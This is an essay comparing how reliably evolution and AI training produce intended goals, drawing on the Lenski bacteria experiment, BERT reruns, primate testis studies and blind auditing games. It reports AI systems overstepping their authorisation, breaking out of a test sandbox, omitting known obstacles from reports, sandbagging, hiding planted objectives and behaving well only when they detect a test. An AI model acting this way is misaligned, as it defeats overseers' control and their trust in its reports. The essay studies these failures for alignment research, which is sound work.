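Pope compares evolution's position to trying to steer a plane to a particular airport only by shaping its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. He also rejects the picture of possible minds as a sphere. Real data in many dimensions usually lie along thin strands with vast empty spaces between them, and he expects the minds we could build soon to be distributed in the same way. For instance, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40 of them. If the training data mostly come from people, he thinks, the resulting minds should be more like ours than the sphere suggests.

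This argument avoids the circularity in Pope's earlier claim about inner alignment failure. Human values existed before any of these models, and before training starts, researchers can count how often a behaviour appears in the data. They could use those counts to predict which behaviours would be easiest to instil, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

Pope is saying that training happens to produce the goals we want, not that developers can make it produce any goal they choose. He is content with that, and doesn't want a method that could just as easily produce an AI obsessed with paperclips.

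"Human values" is also a very broad target. Human writing includes nurses and loan sharks, and advice on both honesty and getting away with fraud. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, responds to a related essay by Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thinks it highly unlikely that training will target exactly human values in general, even if we knew how to specify them. Pope holds that what a mind values depends on its data, its training conditions and its abilities at the time. Mowshowitz asks why that should reassure us when developers keep changing all three.

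Pessimists can add that understanding a goal isn't the same as adopting it. People now understand fitness, but hardly any pursue it. Pope answers that they learned about it too late, after evolution had built their rewards, whereas a model has the concept of human values from early on. The difference is real, but it shows only that training *could* attach a model's goals to those values. Wherever the people or programs scoring a model judge correctly, doing what people value and doing what gets a high score earn the same reward, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did.

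Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether evolution is evidence about AI at all. Pope considers the simple hypothesis that agents trained with rewards just do what they are trained to do. He thinks it is false, but closer to the truth than most of his critics believe. The hypothesis is reassuring about AI. It also predicts that modern people will behave quite differently from their ancestors, because each generation learns from different experiences, so our indifference to fitness doesn't count against it. Mowshowitz replies that if people had turned out to pursue fitness consciously, everyone would have treated this as important evidence about AI, so the fact that they don't must be evidence too.

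Both can be right, because a result that everyone should have expected is weak evidence. Suppose the probability that humans would miss fitness was 0.99 if goals are hard to instil and 0.9 if they are easy. The miss then favours "hard" by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.9), whereas a hit would have favoured "easy" by a factor of 10 (0.1/0.01).

Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to present-day models. He grants that current alignment methods work fairly well on them, and that this is some evidence for Pope's view, because the methods might have failed. But his side predicts that the methods will break down as models become more capable, so both sides roughly expected current models to behave well.

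### A result that experts did not expect

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which surprised both sides. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security.

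The eight questions could have been selected with hindsight, so the team also wrote a wider set and fixed it before testing the models on it. The rate on that set was lower than on the eight questions but still clearly above the original model's.

Before publication, the researchers showed other AI researchers a long list of possible results with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't have predicted the outcome either, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He thought it suggested that models tangle good things together, so training against one damages the rest.

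The survey is useful because it recorded what experts thought before they knew the result, which is easy to explain in hindsight. One explanation is that human writing is full of villains, and an assistant that secretly plants security holes is behaving like one, so the training strengthened the villain as a whole. This fits Pope's view that models take their concepts from the data. But if the model had stayed harmless outside coding, people could just as easily have explained that narrow training has narrow effects.

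Newer work has begun to test the explanations. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn to behave badly in only one field if training also penalises changes in its behaviour elsewhere. Without that penalty, it tends to learn general misbehaviour, which reached a lower loss and was more robust to small changes in the weights. These measurements could have come out the other way. They give a reason to expect the next narrow set of bad examples to cause broad misbehaviour, although the researchers found that reason only after they knew about the first case.

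Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code, its stated target, and also got a change it hadn't targeted, much as Belyaev bred foxes for tameness and also got white spots. Unlike Belyaev, Betley's team could compare its model with the original and with copies trained on harmless code, so it could show that the training caused the change.

### How hindsight enters

Developers learn from their models' failures. OpenAI says it built new tests from failures it had seen in models working on long tasks. For example, it found that models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and it trained them to do better. According to OpenAI, models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use.

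Once developers have adjusted training to pass a test, a model's score on that test is a poor guide to its behaviour in other situations, including new ones that arise in real use. Similarly, a curve that passes through every known point may miss the next one.

A recent example began in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

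Sol's score is some evidence against the simplest version of Pope's argument, since human writing contains many examples of people asking permission. Astra's score supports him, because it suggests that developers can fix such a failure once they notice and measure it. How much it supports him depends partly on the number of attempts, since a model that oversteps 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts without overstepping.

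Developers can also try several versions of a model and release the one that passes a test. If a badly behaved version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and developers try ten such versions independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. The formula for multiple targets applies here too, because each version is another shot at the same target.

A developer can also change the specification after training. For example, a developer might want a model that gives brief answers, get one that asks a lot of questions first, like this, and add curiosity to the specification. The change may be reasonable, but the match between model and specification no longer shows that the developer can produce the traits it aims for. Outsiders can check for this only if they can compare the model with the specification as it stood before training.

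### Claude and the weights behind it

A commenter on *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* compared human status with "Claude", saying that the concept of Claude and the weights of the various Claude models had evolved together. The commenter called creating a concept and aiming at it at the same time an "Anthropic trick". The commenter also thought it was now obvious that developers can grow agents that pursue abstract concepts, but that it would have been valuable to know this twenty years ago.

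Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and says in it that it will work with Claude to update the norms it trains Claude on. Models trained on the document may therefore influence later versions of it.

Whether Anthropic aimed at Claude or drew the target afterwards depends on what "Claude" means. A model can fail to be Claude if the name means a character that Anthropic described before training that model, but not if it means whatever character the released models display. Suppose a description lists forty traits. Anthropic wrote twenty before training the model and added the other twenty after seeing them in it. If the model has all the added traits and twelve of the original ones, it matches 80% of the list, but only 60% of the traits it could have failed to match.

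Traits added to the description become a fairer target for the next model, since that model can fail to show them. But it might have shown them without the description, because it learns from much the same data as the previous model, and that data may include the previous model's conversations. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare it with a model trained in the same way but without the description.

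Status is a harder case than Claude because nobody wrote down what status meant before our ancestors came to want it, so we can't tell which parts of the description are original and which people added later. Anthropic could tell them apart for Claude by keeping dated versions of its description.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall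 Street Journal report did not name.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning that it was less likely to give up when it ran into difficulty. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. If OpenAI had been willing to choose its target afterwards, it could have presented GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that at last finishes its work.

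Whether this was a fair test depends on what OpenAI had committed to beforehand. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, public since April 2025, says the company won't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, public since May 2026, accompanies it; it describes OpenAI's practices and covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act. But Jain described the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra as its conduct, not its level of capability.

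The documents from early September are more relevant. On 1 September OpenAI said it had strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds" after the Hugging Face incident. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, including tests of deception in coding and of behaviour when a search tool is broken. Jain's two complaints concern these same two subjects.

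OpenAI had therefore publicly named the relevant kinds of behaviour at least 25 days before the decision. But neither Jain's statement nor the news coverage gives the score that GPT-6.1 Astra needed or the score it got, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for how high the pass mark was.

There is some reason to accept it. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and a company that chose its targets to fit its products probably wouldn't have chosen this one. OpenAI did have other reasons for caution, after a summer of incidents and with politicians calling for limits on AI. These gave it reason to apply a standard strictly, but they don't suggest that it invented the standard afterwards.

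The decision is evidence against the claim that developers can reliably produce the behaviour they intend. OpenAI had specified that its models should stay within scope, tested for this, and reported a perfect result for GPT-6 Astra on one such test, but the next version was worse at staying within scope. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, especially since companies don't have to announce the models they hold back.

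OpenAI released a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and has introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a page on a test called "Blocker Deception". The card's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

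That sounds a lot like one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may have the fault to a lesser degree, OpenAI may have been more concerned about other kinds of misreporting, or it may have lowered its standard. A pass mark published in September would have let outsiders tell these explanations apart.

The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. This raises the same problem as the coin at the end of the level. If one model always stays within scope and another does so only when it detects a test, they will get the same score on every test the second model detects. Publishing the pass mark in advance does not help to tell them apart.

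## Tests that repeat the process or hide the target

Even when a breeder or an AI developer declares a target in advance, one result doesn't show whether the same process would produce it again, or whether someone who didn't know the target would find it in the finished agent. Researchers can test the first by re-running the process, and the second by planting a goal in an agent and having auditors who don't know the goal look for it.

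Repeating the process can test even a target that somebody chose afterwards. Suppose the restaurant owner had opened twelve identical restaurants for farm labourers. The visitor could meet one cook, choose love of butter as the target, and then visit the other eleven kitchens. The first cook is still not evidence, because the visitor based the target on that cook. But the other eleven might have loved salt instead, so they are a fair test of whether the owner's method tends to produce cooks who love butter.

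### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Each day researchers move 1% of every population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample of the bacteria so that it can later thaw them and compare them with their descendants. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) puts the experiment at 82,000 generations.

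Lenski's team measures fitness by mixing evolved bacteria with a reference strain, letting them compete for food, and dividing the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's. On the curve that best fits the first 50,000 generations, average fitness at the end of that period was about 1.7 times the ancestor's. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of nine populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. The other three were left out because the standard measurement no longer worked on them. Fitness rose over both intervals in all nine. Three measurements in random order have a one-in-six chance of running from lowest to highest, so chance alone would produce this result in all nine populations about once in ten million times.

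This test could have failed, even though whatever selection keeps has the higher fitness by definition. In Kaj Sotala's example of toxin-making bacteria, each new type beats the one before it, but after a full circle the latest type may do no better than the original. Lenski and a colleague had looked for such circles in hundreds of contests between samples from one population and found no sign of them. So fitness behaved like a fixed direction in a flask where the conditions stayed the same.

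*The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor when each grows alone. Selection improved the bacteria's performance in competition while their numbers fell. This was not the direction Jacob Cannell had in mind when he counted copies of human genes, but it matches TekhneMakre's argument that selection favours a larger share and not a larger number.

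The flasks also contain about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, the bacteria's normal food. The citrate is left over from a recipe that microbiologists devised in 1950 for another purpose. *E. coli* normally can't eat citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or fifteen years, one of the twelve populations began to do so, and its flask eventually became visibly cloudier. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* reports that the other eleven populations still couldn't eat citrate.

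The cloudy flask alone might suggest that natural selection is good at producing citrate-eaters, so a test of that idea should leave that flask out. None of the other eleven populations evolved the trait. If each had even a 24% chance of evolving it in that time, all eleven would fail only about 5% of the time. Fitness, however, rose steadily in nine out of nine populations, which would happen only 4% of the time if each had only a 70% chance of a steady rise.

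Human evolution is a single run, so we can conclude far less from it than from repeated runs. A result that occurs in only 10% of runs could still occur in the one we see, so one success can't rule out that the result is that rare.

Lenski's frozen samples also let researchers restart one population from different points in its past. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) used them to study why the ability to eat citrate was so rare. Restarted bacteria from before generation 20,000 never evolved it, and later ones did so only occasionally. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) inserted a working copy of the key mutation into bacteria from many points in the same population's history. It seemed to raise fitness by about 1% in the original ancestor, though the evidence for this was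 weak. In 11 of 23 later strains it reduced fitness, by more than 20% in five of them.

Leon and colleagues conclude that the mutation would have been slightly useful at the start, but that bacteria with better mutations for eating glucose would have crowded it out. Some of those glucose mutations then made the citrate mutation harmful. It succeeded only after further mutations had restored its small benefit and the competition had slowed. So selection favoured eating citrate once the trait existed, but the process usually didn't produce it. Re-runs are the most direct way to distinguish whether selection favours a trait from how often the process produces it.

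Repeated runs don't show what a trait was selected for. The cells in Lenski's flasks grew larger as well as fitter, at least at first, but a dozen matching results don't show whether size helped them or merely accompanied something else that did. The populations also share an ancestor and a diet, so the results show only what is reliable for this strain in these flasks. Bacteria don't have goals in the sense that people do. The experiment shows that a process can be reliable in one respect and erratic in another, but not whether human wants are more like the reliable results or the erratic ones.

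### A hundred copies of one language model

Neural network training is easier to repeat than evolution. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same weights, except in the small final part that gives the answer, and saw the same examples in different orders. On the standard test, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

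The researchers then gave the copies pairs of sentences that share the same words but differ in meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this one, where guessing would score 50%, the best copy scored 66%, the worst scored 0%, and the average was 19%. A copy can do well on the standard test by working out who did what to whom, or by answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. The training examples did little to distinguish these two methods, much as the training levels in CoinRun didn't distinguish the coin from the right-hand end of the level.

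Someone who trained only one copy might have concluded that this kind of training teaches grammar, or that it doesn't, depending on the order the examples happened to be in. With a hundred copies, we can see that the training doesn't reliably produce either result.

McCoy and colleagues focused on these sentences because the results varied most there. The copies behaved fairly consistently on five of the test's six broad categories, so the range from 0% to 66% shows how far runs can diverge, not how far they usually do. But the harder test and its list of likely shortcuts already existed, so the team didn't invent the word-matching shortcut to explain its results.

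Later researchers found that the copies that use grammar and those that match words occupy different "basins", regions of low loss with higher loss between them, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains. Sorting the copies by basin gives almost the same two groups as sorting them by their scores on the harder sentences. So researchers may be able to tell that two runs have learned different things before anyone has thought of a test that separates them, though they would still have to find out what the difference is.

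BERT is far smaller than current models, so these figures are not an estimate of how much today's systems vary. The experiment also repeated only the last and cheapest stage of training. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies would have varied even more if each had gone through every stage. A developer could repeat the last stage for a large model today, but repeating all of the training a hundred times would be enormously expensive.

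They also note that children tend to arrive at similar grammars despite hearing different sentences. This fits Quintin Pope's view that human learning is robust, although the children all share one design.

### Primates as natural repeats

Nobody can rerun primate evolution, but comparing related species is a partial substitute. They share a common ancestor but have lived under different conditions, so biologists can check whether the same conditions tend to lead to the same trait. The standard example is testis size in primates.

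The prediction comes from the theory of sperm competition. When a female mates with several males in a short time, their sperm compete to fertilise her eggs, and a male that produces more sperm tends to father more young. Extra sperm gains a male little if he keeps other males away. Males should therefore have larger testes for their body size in species where females mate with several males. Chimpanzees and gorillas fit this well. Female chimpanzees mate with many males, while a gorilla group usually has one dominant male, and chimpanzees have much larger testes than gorillas even though they are smaller animals.

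A comparison of two species is weak evidence, because someone could choose a pair that fits, so biologists compare many. They first have to allow for body size, because large animals have large organs. *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Brain Size in Primates* describes how to do this for 30 species, including humans. The researchers fitted a line that predicts testis weight from male body weight, then recorded how far above or below the line each species lies. A species whose testes weigh 80 grams when the line predicts 40 counts as having large testes, even if a bigger species has testes weighing 90 grams.

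Researchers also have to decide which species belong in which group. *The evolution of masturbation is associated with postcopulatory selection and pathogen avoidance* sorts 181 primate species into those where females normally mate with one male and those where they mate with several, and drops species that regularly do both. The rule is sensible, but researchers should set it before they look at the testes, because a few hard-to-classify species can easily end up in whichever group fits the hypothesis.

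Both of these studies use testis size as a stand-in for sperm competition, which assumes the two are linked. *Genetic Patterns of Paternity and Testes Size in Mammals* (Soulsbury, 2010) tested this assumption with genetic evidence of who fathered whom. Testis size was related to how often a litter has more than one father and to how many young the dominant male fathers, but not to how many young have a father from outside the group.

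If each of the three measures had a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck, and they were independent, at least one would appear to work 14% of the time, but two or more would less than 1% of the time. The real chance of two or more is probably higher because the measures overlap. We can calculate this only because Soulsbury reported the failure along with the successes.

Shared ancestry is a bigger problem. Suppose an ancestral monkey species had large testes and mated in large mixed groups, and twenty living species inherited both traits. Those species would look like twenty successes for the theory, even though the two traits came together only once. Soulsbury's method corrects for this by taking the animals' family tree into account. Roughly speaking, the strength of the evidence depends on how many times the mating system changed, rather than on the number of living species. If it changed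 eight times independently, and testis size moved in the predicted direction every time, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 256.

Evidence from distantly related animals helps for the same reason. *Rapid decreases in relative testes mass among monogamous birds* reports that biologists have found the link between sperm competition and testis size in butterflies, bats and frogs, which can't all have inherited their mating habits from one ancestor. The comparative method can't rule out a third factor that affects both mating habits and testis size, because nobody assigned the animals to groups at random. Even so, the theory made a definite prediction that didn't depend on measuring testes, and it has passed many tests that it could have failed.

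Claims about what animals want are much harder to test this way. The theory of prestige implies that species whose members learn little from each other should care less about being admired. A biologist could rank species by how much their members learn from each other, but she can't measure desire directly, and she would need a measure of wanting admiration that works for both baboons and people. The method can't test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about fitness at all, because only humans understand what fitness is and there is no other species to compare them with.

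### How much two runs would like each other's worlds

Critics of Pope's argument from human values said they wouldn't expect a second run of evolution to produce the same values as the first. Joe Collman suggested running a toy evolution twice and asking whether creatures from one run would approve of the other run's world, which would test this claim. A small invented model shows what the answer depends on.

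Suppose values have *n* equally important dimensions, such as company versus solitude or variety versus sameness. On each dimension, a run's creatures end up on one side (+1) or the other (−1). Selection fixes *m* of the dimensions, so they are the same in every run, and a coin toss settles each of the rest. Let *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ be the values from run 1 and *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ those from run 2.

A world is a list of numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ that records how far it goes in each direction. Run 1's creatures give it the score

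*a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ

and run 2's creatures score it in the same way with their own values. Nobody can have unlimited amounts of everything, so we fix the size of the world by requiring that *x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ² = *n*. The best world for run 1 then has every *x* equal to the matching *a*, and run 1 gives it a score of *n*, the highest possible. Run 2 gives the same world

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ

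Each fixed dimension adds 1 to this sum. Each of the others adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, so on average they add nothing. Run 2's average score is therefore *m*, or *m*/*n* of its maximum. If selection fixes three dimensions out of ten, creatures from one run get on average 30% of their maximum score in a world designed by creatures from the other run. In a world chosen at random, they would average 0%.

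Pairs of runs vary a lot around this average. The seven coin tosses have 128 equally likely results. In one of them the two runs match completely, and in 29 of them the world that scores highest in run 1 scores zero or below in run 2.

The 30% also depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption, with three of ten dimensions fixed | Average share of the best possible score |
|---|---|
| All dimensions matter equally | 30% |
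| Each fixed dimension matters three times as much as each of the others | 79% |
| Each fixed dimension matters a third as much as each of the others | 5% |
| A world is worthless unless all ten directions are right | 0.8% |
| The two runs build one world together | about 80% |

The weights have such a large effect because they count twice, first when run 1's creatures push their world further in the directions they care about most, and again when run 2's creatures give those same directions more weight in their score. The fourth row is close to Collman's fear that the best world by one set of values could be nearly worthless by another.

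In the last row, the two sides put all their resources into the directions they agree on. If they agree on *k* dimensions out of *n*, each side gets √(*k*/*n*) of its maximum, and with ten dimensions *k* is 6.5 on average. Alex Turner imagined this kind of bargain between lovers of bunnies and lovers of spiders. But creatures strike such bargains when neither side can take everything, so a powerful AI might have no reason to strike one with us. Much of the disagreement between Turner and Collman is about whether values add up or need every part to be right, and whether the two sides would have to share.

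The model also shows how a single comparison can mislead. Two runs agree on 6.5 of the ten dimensions on average, although selection fixed only three. Anyone who listed what the two had in common would credit selection with about twice as much as it did. More runs weed out the coincidences, because the average number of dimensions on which *r* runs all agree is

*m* + (*n* − *m*)/2^(*r* − 1)

With three runs this is 4.75, with five it is about 3.4, and with twelve, the number of Lenski's flasks, it is almost exactly three. With one run it is ten. People who look only at human values have just one run, so every value they see could be one that selection would have fixed anyway, and they have no second run to compare it with.

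A researcher who ran a real toy evolution wouldn't know *m* or *n* beforehand, and would have to estimate the ratio from how much the creatures in each run liked the other runs' worlds. Collman couldn't yet see the test working. The toy creatures might give silly answers, and it would be hard to tell whether these came from the toy or from something important about evolution. For example, a program that only chases dots on a screen has no basis for judging a world without dots. The test can therefore show how often values recur under a particular set of invented rules, but applying that figure to people or AI systems would be a large further step.

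### Planted goals and blind auditors

Re-running a process shows whether it keeps producing the same agent, but someone still has to judge what that agent wants. Judges who know the expected answer may see it even if it isn't there. In an auditing game, one team trains an AI model to have a particular goal and records it, and other people try to discover the goal without seeing the record. They can't choose a target to fit what they find, because their answer will be compared with the recorded goal.

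Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the hidden objective. The objective was so odd and specific that three teams were very unlikely to have found it by luck.

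Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built one for an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version has one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and they trained each behaviour in four ways. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every version sixteen times with each set of tools.

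When the investigator could only chat with the models, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool raised this to 58%. With that tool, a second AI writes many varied pieces of text, and the model under investigation continues them outside the usual conversation format. Most tools that look inside the model helped less, and one that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the models then often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

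The investigator had ten guesses per attempt, and another AI counted the attempt as a success if any guess captured the planted behaviour. If each guess had a 5% chance of matching by luck, at least one would match about 40% of the time, which is more often than the investigator succeeded by chatting. The comparison between tools is more reliable because every tool got the same ten guesses. In one set of attempts on a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded once in sixteen tries by chatting and fifteen times with the text tool, a difference that extra guesses can't explain.

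Success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour and how they stopped the model confessing it. When they trained the model on documents describing the behaviour and used the milder of two methods to prevent confession, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts, averaged across its tools. When they trained it on example conversations and used the stronger method, this fell to 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chatting by more than about two percentage points. Failing to find a hidden goal in a model like this is therefore very weak evidence that it has none.

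Auditors in these games know that there is something to find, but in real life a model may have no hidden goal. An auditor who always finds one is like a man who draws a target around his bullet hole. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore included innocent models in a game about "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on tests). Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that in the main game the auditors accused all three innocent models and classified only one of the five models correctly. After a further round with more powerful methods they got two right, one fewer than if they had called all five innocent.

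Asking the model directly has the same weakness. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked an ordinary version of Llama, with no planted objective, 22 yes-or-no questions. It falsely confessed on four, agreeing among other things that it had a hidden objective and a goal it wasn't meant to disclose to users. If ordinary models confess to a given question 18% of the time and models with a hidden goal do so 60% of the time, a confession raises the odds of a hidden goal by a factor of only about 3.3.

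Researchers can also get impressive results when they already know the target. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), they planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting an imaginary dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They then searched the models' internal activity for patterns that were stronger when the planted objective was at work. The top-ranked pattern was the right one in all six runs. But to make this comparison, they needed to know which prompts would bring out the objective. The test shows that the models contain readable traces of their goals, but it doesn't show that an auditor who didn't know the objective would find them.

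All these goals were also planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, fairly legible part of it, so a goal that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to spot. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise considers it unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. Success with planted goals therefore shows that a method can work when the answer is known, but doesn't establish how well it works otherwise.

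Researchers could still check a developer's aim with a blind audit. Auditors who hadn't read the model's specification would describe what the model seems to pursue. A separate panel would then use that description to try to pick out the real specification from among nine invented ones. By luck alone, the panel would be right one time in ten, and would be right about five different models only one time in 100,000. If the description was vague enough to fit all ten specifications, the panel would do no better than luck, so the test would also catch targets that are too broad. The invented specifications would have to be plausible, and the auditors would need to look beyond what the model says about itself, since a model trained on its specification may be able to recite it without following it.

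Biologists could try something similar with animals. One group would describe a species' food, predators and social life, but not its behaviour, and another would predict what its members want. This would be difficult with humans, because every biologist already knows what humans want.

### What each test rules out

Each method deals with a different way of being fooled, and their costs vary widely:

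| Test | What it can rule out | Cost and main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding for a declared target | That someone copied the target from the result | Decades for foxes, a few years or less for beetles; one success may still be a fluke |
| Re-running the process | That the result was an accident of one run | Daily work since 1988 for the bacteria; cheap for the last stage of AI training, but very expensive for all of it |
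| Comparing related species | That a trait and a condition went together only once | Fairly cheap where measurements exist; shared ancestry reduces the number of real repeats, and a third factor may explain the link |
| Running a toy evolution several times | That every value seen in one run was bound to appear, at least under the toy's rules | Mostly computing time; the result may not apply outside the toy |
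| Blind auditing with innocent decoys | That auditors found a goal only because they knew or expected it | 240 person-hours for five models in the British game; planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones |
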